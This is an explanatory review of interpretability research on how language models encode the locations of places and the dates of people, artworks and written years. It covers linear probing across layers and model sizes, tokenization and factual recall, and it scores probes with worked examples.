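# How Representations of Space and Time Emerge Across Layers and Model Scale in Language Models

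## What is measured: layers, probes, places and dates

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It is not given a map or a calendar, but when it processes a place name, a linear formula applied to its internal numbers can estimate the place's latitude and longitude. A similar formula can estimate the year in which a historical figure died. The estimates improve through roughly the first half of the network's layers and then level off, and they are better in larger models. Some researchers see these representations of space and time as the beginnings of a model of the world, while others see them as a by-product of which words tend to occur together.

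In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) developed the experimental design that later studies keep reusing. They posted the paper in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

### From a name to an activation

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-ran part of the experiment and found that the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of openly released research models, splits 97% of the names into more than one token, with a median of three.

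Each token then becomes a vector, i.e. a list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and 8,192 entries in the 70-billion-parameter version. It passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part and a part called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and each part computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the update for one layer in a form that simplifies to

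h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and the other two terms are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP. This running vector is the token's residual stream, and researchers save its value at a given layer as the activation. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the activation after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus forty outputs, two from each layer.

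Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention "head" scores how well the current position matches itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that later positions are excluded. Experimenters therefore read a name's activation at its last token. At "Caspian" the model has no access to the "Sea" that follows, so the final token is the first position where it can combine the whole name. At what Barenholtz calls layer 0, before any attention, the activation at the last token is just that token's fixed starting vector. If "Sea" is a single token, the Caspian Sea and the Black Sea have identical activations there.

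The MLP handles each token on its own. It projects the vector into a much longer list, applies a nonlinear function to the entries of that list one at a time, and projects back down. A neuron is one entry of the longer list. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses the word in this sense and gives the version of the MLP found in Llama models:

MLP(x) = W_down ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

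Here σ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, so a neuron's activation in Llama-2 is the product of two numbers. A neuron's input weights determine what it responds to, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream.

Neurons are natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Barez and colleagues point out that nothing singles out the individual entries of the residual stream in this way. A property such as latitude may therefore lie along any direction, spread over thousands of entries. Looking at the entries one by one would probably miss it, so researchers use a probe to find the direction.

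### The probing experiment

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token in every layer. In the basic version, only a start-of-text marker came before the name. They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but their weights are public, which the method requires.

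For a list of n names, each layer yields a table of numbers A with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of the residual stream. The true answers go into a second table, Y, with one column for a date or two for latitude and longitude. The model itself stays frozen. For each layer separately, Gurnee and Tegmark then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

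W holds the probe's weights, with one weight per activation entry for each quantity to predict. Multiplying A by W gives the predictions, so an estimated latitude is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The first term, ‖Y − AW‖², is the total squared error on the training names. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary least squares, and increasing λ shrinks the weights toward zero. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 or 8,192 weights per coordinate could easily fit chance patterns in the training names. The right-hand expression is the exact solution, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and I is the identity matrix. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training set, predicting the values for each name from a fit to all the others and keeping the λ with the smallest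 error.

The fitted weights Ŵ then produce predictions for names that played no part in the fit, and only those predictions count toward the score.

The probe is kept simple because a more flexible one can build the answer itself from other information, and a good score then reflects the probe's ability rather than what the model represents. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried small neural networks with 256 hidden units as probes, which brought little or no improvement.

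### The six lists of names

| Dataset | Names | Quantity to predict | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | Los Angeles; St. Peter's Basilica; Caspian Sea |
| United States places | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | Fenway Park; Columbia University; Riverside County |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | Borden Avenue Bridge; Trump International Hotel |
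| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | Cleopatra; Dante Alighieri; Carl Sagan |
| Artworks (songs, films, books) | 31,321 | release date, 1950 to 2020 | Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody; Stephen King's It |
| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date, 2010 to 2020 | "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" |

The world places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped any place whose English Wikipedia article drew fewer than 5,000 views over 2018–2020, reasoning that a model is unlikely to have learned about places that almost nobody writes or reads about. They applied the same cutoff to the artworks. This biases the data toward the English-speaking world. They also note that the list has far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country.

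Some of the data cleaning prevents misleading probe results. About a quarter of the world place names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe at the last token would have read the word "Iowa", so the list uses "Iowa's Dallas County" instead. A probe could also learn a singer's decade from one song in the training set and use it to date another in the test set. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all works by one creator on the same side of the split between training and test names, and did the same for New York buildings in the same complex.

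The time datasets are rougher. The list of historical figures was meant to include the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, with fame judged, imperfectly, by the number of the person's Wikidata entry. Over three thousand years, that would make 105,000 people, but the list has 37,539, so many decades must fall well short of 350. The headlines come from the New York Times and include only stories from the first ten pages of the print edition and from desks that cover current events. Headlines with a question mark were removed. Even so, many of the rest could presumably have run in any year.

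### Scoring the predictions

The main score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

Take five invented cities and a probe for latitude.

| City | True latitude | Predicted latitude | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | 10° | 16° | 36 |
| Olbeck | 20° | 14° | 36 |
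| Merrow | 30° | 32° | 4 |
| Quist | 40° | 44° | 16 |
| Hale | 50° | 42° | 64 |

The squared errors add up to 156. The true latitudes have a mean of 30°, and their squared distances from it add up to 400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400 = 1,000. So R² = 1 − 156/1,000, or about 0.84. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a standard function for calculating R², perfect predictions give 1, always predicting the mean gives 0, and predictions worse than that give a negative value. With two coordinates, the usual practice is to average their R² values.

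Spearman correlation compares only the order of the true and predicted values. The probe's predicted latitudes put the cities in the right order except that they swap Tarn with Olbeck and Quist with Hale, which gives a correlation of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. This measure can differ widely from R². For example, a second probe that put every city exactly 20 degrees too far north would have a Spearman correlation of 1 but an R² of −1. Such a gap suggests that the activations hold the right arrangement but the probe has failed to convert it into degrees.

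Distances in kilometres have a different drawback. Gurnee and Tegmark write that a 500 km error is far more serious on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. Their proximity error adjusts for this by measuring the fraction of other entities that the probe placed closer to an entity's true location than it placed the entity itself. The probe missed Tarn's latitude by 6 degrees, but it placed Olbeck at 14°, only 4 degrees from Tarn's true latitude. Olbeck is the only one of the four other cities placed closer, so Tarn's error is 0.25. Olbeck, Quist and Hale also get 0.25 and Merrow gets 0, so the average is 0.2. Lower is better, and random predictions would average 0.5.

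Barenholtz closely replicated the results with the released names and the original split, obtaining an R² of 0.87 for world coordinates and 0.78 for year of death from Llama-2-7B, against the published 0.88 and 0.79. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses 29,503 of the artworks and 17,381 of the American places, with last-token activations from the same model, to look for curved structures that a single straight direction would miss.

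A probe can have a high R² and still misplace locations by hundreds of kilometers, though, because coordinates vary so widely across the globe. On a subset of about 6,000 test places, Barenholtz measured R² of 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude in Llama-2-7B, with a median error of 758 km. An error that large in any direction would put Paris outside mainland France.

### Decodable information and used information

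A good probe score shows that the information can be extracted, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark make this point when they introduce their method, citing an experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020).

That experiment trained sentence-processing networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Ravichander and colleagues then probed the networks for tense on other sentences. One network scored 82.8%, almost the same as its counterpart trained on ordinary data (82.9%), where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When random vectors replaced them, the score for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe can therefore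 detect a property in the activations because it was already present in the word vectors, even if the task doesn't require it.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs an untrained toy model whose last internal state is the correct label, 0 or 1. The model scores its first answer as 0 and its second as the label minus 2, which is either −2 or −1. The first score is always higher, so the model always gives the first answer. A probe on the internal state would be right in every case, but the model is right only when the label is 0.

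Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, such as removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the output changes. Negative results from both probes and interventions are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues caution that the output may stay the same only because the model also holds the information elsewhere, and that a probe may score low because the probe itself is weak.

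### Three senses of "emergence"

Papers on language models use the word "emergence" loosely. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object that sudden jumps have little to do with the scientific concept. They would reserve the word for cases where good performance comes with new, simplified internal descriptions that the system actually uses. A probe score alone cannot establish that. For places and dates, the word usually means only that a readout improves as one of three things increases.

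In *The Birth of Knowledge*, a study of Pythia models, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) distinguish between position in the stack of layers ("space"), number of parameters ("scale") and progress through training ("time"). Their "space" and "time" do not refer to geography or dates.

Studies of emergence across training compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Only this comparison gives direct evidence of when a model learns something. Each checkpoint needs a new probe because internal directions drift during training, and Barez and colleagues note that a probe from one checkpoint works less well on another. Studies of emergence across size compare finished models, which may differ in training data as well as parameter count.

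Emergence across layers happens within a single pass of one trained model. The weights are fixed, and each layer adds more computation on the name. A rising curve means that a linear formula can extract the location more easily from later layers. It doesn't show the order in which the model learned things. A model could learn all its geography in one short stretch of training and still need fifteen layers to compute a town's location. To compare curves from models with different numbers of layers, researchers use relative depth, which is the layer's number as a share of the total. Layer 19 of 32 is at about 60% depth, where Gurnee and Tegmark report several of their comparisons.

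## How accuracy for named places and people changes from layer to layer

Gurnee and Tegmark's layer curves have much the same shape across their nine models and six lists of names. R² rises smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levels off. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so its plateau starts at around layer 16.

The plateau is higher for some lists than for others. At 60% depth, the probes for Llama-2-7B reach an R² of 0.88 for world places, 0.80 for American places and 0.79 for both historical figures and artworks, but only 0.56 for headlines and 0.22 for places in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark expected a poor result for New York because most of the places on that list are obscure. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of how to interpret probe scores, repeated the New York probe and got 0.218, compared with the published 0.219. It also argues that scores this low could come from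 spelling alone, because the names can contain a borough or a number.

The smooth rise makes it unlikely that one layer supplies all the locations at once, but it is weaker evidence about how the location of any single name emerges. If Oslo's location became readable abruptly at layer 5 and a Norwegian village's abruptly at layer 14, a score over thousands of names could still rise smoothly.

### The starting point

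Gurnee and Tegmark's curves begin at layer 1, after attention and an MLP have each acted on the name once. Barenholtz applied the same method at layer 0 of Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, where the activation is only the starting vector of the name's last token. Barenholtz also tried averaging the starting vectors of all the name's tokens. The table compares the R² of both versions with that of the best later layer.

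| What the probe reads | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude | Llama-2-7B, year of death | Pythia-2.8B, latitude / longitude | Pythia-2.8B, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token at layer 0 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Average of all tokens at layer 0 | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Last token at the best layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 |

The probe for coordinates starts at more than half its final score, although it usually receives only a fragment of the name. Some fragments are presumably strong clues to location. A name that ends in "shire" is probably English, and the country alone gives a fairly good estimate of latitude and longitude. The last piece of a surname is presumably a weaker clue to the century in which someone died.

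In Llama-2-7B, a place's position within its continent can be predicted much better from later activations than from early ones, but its position within its country is still predicted poorly. Barenholtz subtracted each continent's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlated what was left. From layer 0 to layer 24, this correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.80 for latitude and from 0.14 to 0.50 for longitude. With country averages subtracted instead, it rises from 0.10 to 0.35 for latitude and from 0.05 to 0.23 for longitude.

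Barenholtz reports scores for layer 19, which is at 60% depth, between the start and the best layer. Llama-2-7B reaches 0.89 there for both coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. These scores are almost identical to those at layer 24, though they come from random splits of the names and so are not strictly comparable with the table. Pythia-2.8B also gains at most 0.02 after layer 19, and both results are consistent with a plateau.

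Barenholtz chose the best layer by testing ten layers on names held back from the training set. Layer 24 scored highest in every case except year of death in Pythia, where layer 28 did. When accuracy is nearly flat across layers, small chance differences in the data can decide which layer scores highest, so these results are weak evidence of a real peak at 75% or 88% depth.

### Joining the pieces of a name

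Most names span several tokens, so part of the rise in accuracy could come from the model combining those tokens. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes this as the first of four stages of processing and calls it detokenization. As evidence, it reports that attention heads in early layers focus more on the five preceding tokens than heads in later layers do. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models assemble subjects such as "Beats Music" in their early layers.

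Barenholtz's averages combine every token in a name before any layer has processed them, so they give a rough idea of how much joining the tokens could explain. For coordinates in Llama-2-7B, using the average instead of the last token raises the mean R² from 0.525 to 0.565, which closes about a tenth of the gap to the layer 24 score. For year of death, it closes nearly half the gap. The beginning of a person's name is probably as good a clue to their era as the end.

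Having all of a name's tokens is therefore not enough. But averaging is a crude way to combine them, because it ignores their order and gives each token the same contribution whatever its neighbors. "South" shifts the estimate equally in "South Korea" and "South Dakota". A model that combines the two words properly could gain more than the average does, so the figures of one tenth and one half are not upper limits on how much combining tokens contributes.

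Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured how long Llama-2-7B takes to join the pieces of a word. They split 8,933 common English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole into two pieces each. If the model joins the pieces correctly, its activation for the split word should end up close to its activation for the whole word. They compared the two activations at layer 30 using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored only 0.48.

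They then copied activations from successful runs into failed ones, a method called activation patching. In pairs like "poor" and "error", the second piece is the same, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece. Copying only the layer-1 attention output closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and the successful one, as the model began to treat "err" plus "or" as "poor". In pairs with the same first piece and different second pieces, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the layer-1 MLP output closed 53% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in a signal from the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the later one.

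To see when this process finishes, they copied the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. The copy closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words split into two pieces, and by layer 6, about a fifth of the way through the network, for words split into six. The probe's R² for places and dates keeps rising for roughly ten more layers.

Busigin and Pinter acknowledge a gap in this argument. Their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, and multi-token proper names have none. The model must also combine several whole words in a name like "Borden Avenue Bridge", which may take more layers than repairing one split word. Still, joining would have to take far more layers for names than for ordinary words to account for the whole rise.

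### Identifying the place or person

Even after the model combines a name's tokens, the name can still be ambiguous. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of the 31 Washington Counties in the United States. A place can also have several names, and the model needs some way to treat them alike.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where models identify who or what a name refers to. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, varied prompts about each of 200 well-known people, cities and countries. For each name, they searched for the MLP neuron whose activation at the name's last token was strongest and most consistent across the prompts. For 99% of the names, that neuron was in layers 0 to 5. The same neuron usually ranked first when they misspelled "Barack Obama", and the results were similarly stable for variants of "FBI" and for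 "Paris" in different languages. This suggests that these neurons don't just respond to one particular string of tokens.

Interventions suggest that these neurons give access to facts about the entity. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the Obama neuron by −3, their measure of the model's recall about Obama dropped from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The team also replaced names in questions with a placeholder and activated the matching neuron at the placeholder. For questions the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated a different entity's neuron.

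If Llama-2 works similarly, it should identify famous places well before the plateau. But the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models, which included Llama-3.1-8B, and all 200 names were popular. Most places in the probing experiment are much less famous, and the model may need more layers to identify them or may never do so. Identification matters for the score. Barenholtz found that fixed vectors for already identified Wikipedia entities close most of the gap between word vectors and Llama-2 (described in a later section).

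A linear probe is tested on names it was not trained on, so it needs activations that do more than uniquely identify each place. If the activation for Lyon contained only a code unrelated to the codes for other places, a probe fitted to those places could not predict Lyon's latitude. The activation must also contain properties that Lyon shares with places in the training set, such as being in France, or a direction that tracks latitude itself.

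### Recalling facts about the place or person

Factual recall is a plausible source of those shared properties. Gurnee and Tegmark cite Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023), who found that early-to-middle MLP layers output information about the subject of a factual statement, typically at the subject's last token. The probe's accuracy rises at the same token position and in roughly the same layers.

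*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how an MLP can add information about a named place. For instance, a neuron that responds to the features of a certain landmark could add directions that represent its city and country. Later layers can respond to those additions, which would explain why accuracy rises over many layers instead of all at once. This explanation is an inference, because the experiments on recall did not measure coordinates.

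More recent work suggests that the MLP's role varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared models with restoration experiments, in which a researcher disrupts the subject in the input, restores internal states one at a time and measures how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. The effects were concentrated in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but in early attention layers in models based on Qwen. So facts may enter the residual stream early in all these models, but through different components.

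*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a model with layers numbered 0 to 31 and locates the important information about the subject in layers 0 to 14, at the subject's own tokens. Information about the answer appears in layers 15 to 31, at the final token of the prompt. The switch happens almost exactly where Gurnee and Tegmark's probing curves level off.

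The evidence for recall is therefore that the positions and layers match. Gurnee and Tegmark expect the components behind factual recall to build the representations of space and time as well, but they did not test this. A direct test would switch off the MLP outputs at the last token of each name, a few layers at a time, and measure how far the probe's accuracy falls. It would also need to distinguish whether the model recalls something like a latitude or recalls the country, region and language, from which the probe estimates a latitude.

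### What the surrounding text changes

A question placed before a name can influence the activation at the name, so Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether models represent location and date only when asked about them. They put questions such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the names of places, and similar questions about release dates before the titles of artworks. Accuracy barely changed compared with using the names alone.

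The researchers had reason to expect this, because a model processes a name before the text that follows it, so training should favor a representation that suits many possible continuations. Adding that a place is in the United States or in New York City also made little difference, even though this was meant to clarify ambiguous names like "City Hall". Perhaps few names on the lists were ambiguous enough for the hint to matter.

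Accuracy fell by a surprising amount when Gurnee and Tegmark put a different set of ten random tokens before each name. They do not explain the drop. One possibility is that attention mixes irrelevant information into the name's activation, which adds noise for the probe. Another is that the random tokens make it harder for the model to combine the name's tokens or identify the entity. Either way, the activation depends on more than the name, and a score measured on bare names may overstate how well a probe would do on the same names in messy text.

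Writing the names in all capitals also reduced accuracy, though less. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that it disrupts detokenization. A name in all capitals usually breaks into different tokens, so the early layers have to form the same representation from less familiar pieces. The moderate drop suggests that they often succeed, which is consistent with the stable neurons that Yona and colleagues found for misspelled names.

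The probe dated headlines notably better from a full stop added at the end than from the last word, which often carries little information about the date. In the headline about the Hajj pilgrims, "Socially Distanced" dates the story, but the probe normally reads the activation at "Hajj". Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that models use full stops to store a summary of the sentence. The headline curves may therefore be low partly because the probe reads the wrong token.

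*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that when the subject of a statement is a single token, the next token plays a larger part in recalling the fact. The paper suggests that a single position gives the model too little room to accumulate the necessary information. If that applies to geography, some information about a place like "Paris" may appear just after the name, at a position the standard probe doesn't read.

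### Why accuracy levels off

No experiment has established why the curves flatten near the middle, but Llama-2-70B's higher scores rule out the simplest explanation, that the data limit the scores. The Llama-2-7B curve for headlines flattens even though its R² at 60% depth is only 0.56, while Llama-2-70B reaches 0.75 on the same headlines. For New York, the score rises from 0.22 in the smaller model to 0.36 in the larger one.

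A more likely explanation is that the model has finished retrieving what it can about the name, and the remaining layers mainly use that information to predict the next token. The timing of these stages in *Functional Abstraction* suggests this, as does *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which decoded predictions from intermediate layers while models recalled facts. When an answer had several tokens, the first one needed the most layers to become the top prediction. The second half of a network therefore helps with prediction even if it adds no further facts about the subject.

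This would explain why accuracy stops rising, but not why it stays high. The residual stream may explain that, though this is also an inference. Layers only add to the stream, so information about location remains readable unless later additions cancel or obscure it, and there is a good deal of room for other information in other directions.

R² may also make the plateau look flatter than it is. Barenholtz calculated that predicting the average coordinates of each place's true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Differences in position within countries therefore account for only 3 or 4% of the variation. If late layers corrected a town's predicted position from the wrong side of France to the right one, the curve for world places would hardly change. Layer-by-layer scores within countries would show whether late layers make such corrections.

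*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to test the retrieval account. A diffusion language model fills in masked tokens and can use the text on both sides of each gap. In the model studied, information about a fact stayed at the subject's tokens until roughly layer 24 and moved to the masked answer between layers 25 and 28. If the plateau in Llama-2 begins when the model stops processing the name and starts using it, a probe on the subject's tokens in a diffusion model might keep improving until a much later layer. The study did not probe for coordinates, so this remains a prediction.

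### Models in which the last layers do best

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, report a different pattern in three recent models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. In most of their tests, the error in predicted coordinates fell substantially toward the later layers and was lowest near the final one. Godey and colleagues also remark that the last layer is usually best.

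Chu and colleagues fine-tuned each model to take a location and produce phrases from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, such as "Three blocks from the nearest beach". They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In different versions, the model received the location as written coordinates, the code of a map square, or a continuous vector inserted among its token vectors.

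For the probing experiment, the researchers reversed the task. The prompt quoted a phrase and asked for its latitude and longitude, and they started the model's reply with the phrase followed by "is at". They saved the activation from five layers of each model at the point where the coordinates should follow. They then trained a separate small neural network for each layer to predict the location from that activation.

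The position of that activation is probably the most important difference from Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment. They probed at the end of a name, where the model could continue in many ways. After "is at", the model has to produce coordinates, so the location is now the answer to the prompt. *Functional Abstraction* found answer information at the final token of the prompt in the second half of the network. We would therefore expect a late minimum there, even in a model whose probe accuracy at the name itself levels off halfway through the layers.

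The question in the prompt is a less likely cause by itself, since Gurnee and Tegmark found that such questions make almost no difference at the end of a name. It could still matter in combination with the new position, because it specifies what the model should produce there.

Every fine-tuned model had a lower error than its untuned counterpart. Fine-tuning may also change which layer has the lowest error, because LoRA changes the computation in many layers and the models were trained to link phrases to locations in these two cities. Chu and colleagues took the phrases for the probing experiment, including the test phrases, from the fine-tuning data, so some of the accuracy may reflect memorized pairs. Several phrases can also come from one listing and share its coordinates, and a random split can put them in both the training and test data. Neither problem obviously favors late layers,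 but both make the results harder to compare with tests on unseen names.

The choice of probe and layers could also affect which layer appears to have the lowest error. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a small neural network performs little better than a linear probe, but they tested this at 60% depth, and it may not hold near the output. Measuring only five layers also gives just a rough location for the minimum. If error levels off but keeps falling slightly, it would be lowest at the last layer measured, although Chu and colleagues describe a drop too large for this to be the full explanation.

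Finally, their probe had to find a location within one city, while a probe for world places can score well by finding the right country. Finer distinctions might need more layers. Gurnee and Tegmark's New York curves are weak evidence against this, since they also level off around halfway but their scores are low. One could separate these explanations by probing a single model both at the end of a name and after "is at", before and after fine-tuning, with the same probe at every layer.

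## How years and dates written out in a text are processed across layers

The name "Dante" doesn't contain a date, so a model can place him in the fourteenth century only from what it learned in training. A written year such as "1874" gives the date directly, but the model still has to join the digits if the tokenizer has separated them, recognize the number as a year, and perhaps relate it to the present or to what happened then. If accuracy for names climbs through the first half of the layers mainly because the model is retrieving facts, a written year should become readable at an earlier layer.

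Results for written dates can only be compared indirectly with those for names, because studies of written dates use different tasks. The model compares two dates, completes a sentence or answers a question, and some studies read the activation at the end of the prompt instead of the end of the date.

### Joining the digits

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compared how tokenizers split dates. For 27 October 1606, written as 10271606, they found these pieces:

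| Tokenizer | Pieces |
|---|---|
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 |
| Qwen and Gemma | 1, 0, 2, 7, 1, 6, 0, 6 |

No tokenizer keeps the year whole. OLMo's tokens at least don't cross the boundaries between month, day and year, while Llama 3's token "716" combines the end of the day with the start of the year. Bhatia and colleagues scored each split with penalties for broken components, lost separators and extra tokens. Across six models and four historical periods, worse splits were associated with lower accuracy on questions about dated events (a correlation of −0.61). This figure is only a rough guide, because they set the penalty weights by hand and the models also differed in size.

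When every digit is a separate token, "1874" and "2024" both end in the token "4", so any information about the century that a probe recovers at that token must come from attention to the earlier digits.

Bhatia and colleagues tested how early in their layers four Qwen2.5 models assemble dates. They gave the models pairs of dates in two formats, such as 20250314 and 14/03/2025, and used a linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt to classify whether the two dates were the same. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the first layer at which the probe reached 80%, with relative depth in brackets.

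| Model | Dates from 1600–2010 | Dates from 2010–2025 | Dates from 2025–2599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12 (50%) | never | 12 (50%) |
| 1.5B | 15 (54%) | 16 (57%) | 15 (54%) |
| 3B | 8 (22%) | 21 (58%) | 8 (22%) |
| 7B | 4 (14%) | 17 (61%) | 4 (14%) |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models recover dates earlier in the network for all three periods. Their figures support this for old and future dates, apart from a slight reversal between the two smallest models. But for recent dates, the three models that reach 80% do so at nearly the same relative depth.

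The delay for recent dates seems more likely to come from their narrow range than from uneven splitting of the prefix "20". They propose the splitting explanation, but Qwen's tokenizer separates every digit. Two random dates between 1600 and 2010 usually differ by decades or centuries, so a rough comparison is often enough. Between 2010 and 2025, every year starts with "20", and about one random pair in sixteen falls in the same year. The 7B model may therefore be able to compare years roughly by layer 4, but whole dates precisely only by layer 17. Layer 4 is early even for a rough comparison, because attention must already have carried information about both dates to the end of the prompt.

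Frequent exposure in training may help models handle badly split dates. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on date questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. In date arithmetic, worse splitting was strongly correlated with lower accuracy in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but only weakly in English (−0.17). They also measured how well a linear probe could recover dates from each model's activations. This score correlated strongly with accuracy on the questions in English (0.77) and Chinese (0.75), less so in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and barely in Hausa (0.10).

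A regression over 285,000 answers from 19 models divided the languages in the same way. Splitting was the better predictor in Arabic and Hausa, while the probe score was better in the other three languages. A model trained on few Hausa dates may never learn to join their pieces, in which case the arrangement of years in later layers would matter little. However, the evidence is correlational and covers only two languages with little training data.

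The same study plotted the activations for the years 1990 to 2024 along their principal components at five layers of a Qwen 3 model, with a line joining consecutive years in each language. At layer 0 the lines are tangled. By layer 7 the languages have separated, and at layer 14 the English, German and Chinese lines begin to straighten. They are nearly straight at layer 21, while the Hausa years remain in a cluster. The straightening starts at about half depth, where the curve for named people levels off. But the plots show only the directions of greatest variation. A linear probe could find the year at an earlier layer, either along a direction the plots omit or from a curved arrangement, as discussed in a later section.

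### Telling a year from another number

After "In 1960 there", a model usually continues with "was" or "were", while after a future year it is more likely to continue with "is", "are" or "will". In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in OLMo2-7B's residual stream that controls this choice. They used activation patching to replace only the value along a candidate direction with the value from a prompt with a different year. If that direction controls the choice, the verb should change to suit the new year.

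A direction at the last token of the year worked from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction succeeded in 14% of cases, the share of pairs in which both years require the same tense anyway. Unlike a probe score, this result shows that the model uses the information.

The next test used replacement values from numbers in sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is". At layer 4, these values changed the tense as successfully as values from real years would. They succeeded 86% of the time at layer 14 and 35% at layer 20. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that in early layers the direction fits any number that looks like a year, and that it becomes specific to years in later layers.

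Another of their controls casts doubt on the second half of that conclusion. When they put real years into the same prompt written in capital letters, success also fell, from 74% at layer 4 to 39% at layer 20. The later directions may be tied to the wording of the original prompt as much as to the meaning of the number. The layer 4 result is firmer and suggests that the direction there holds something like the number's size, whatever the number is used for.

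Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, found features for written years at similar layers of another model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time, so that each feature is easier to interpret than a neuron. They asked the model who held a post or won a prize in a given year, and kept the features that were active at the year's tokens and influenced the answer. Of these features, 31 were active for every year from 2020 to 2024, and most of the 31 were in layers 4 to 7 of the model's 26. Typical descriptions of them are "numbers representing years" and "years starting with the number 20".

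To test whether the model's answers depend on these features, Govindan and colleagues reversed and amplified their activations, which disturbs the model more than switching them off. Before the change, when asked about 2020, the model gave the correct answer for that year a probability 5.2 percentage points higher than that of the answer it gives when asked about the most recent case. After the change, the "most recent" answer was 3.5 points more probable. Doing the same to 31 random features only reduced the correct answer's original lead to 4.8 points.

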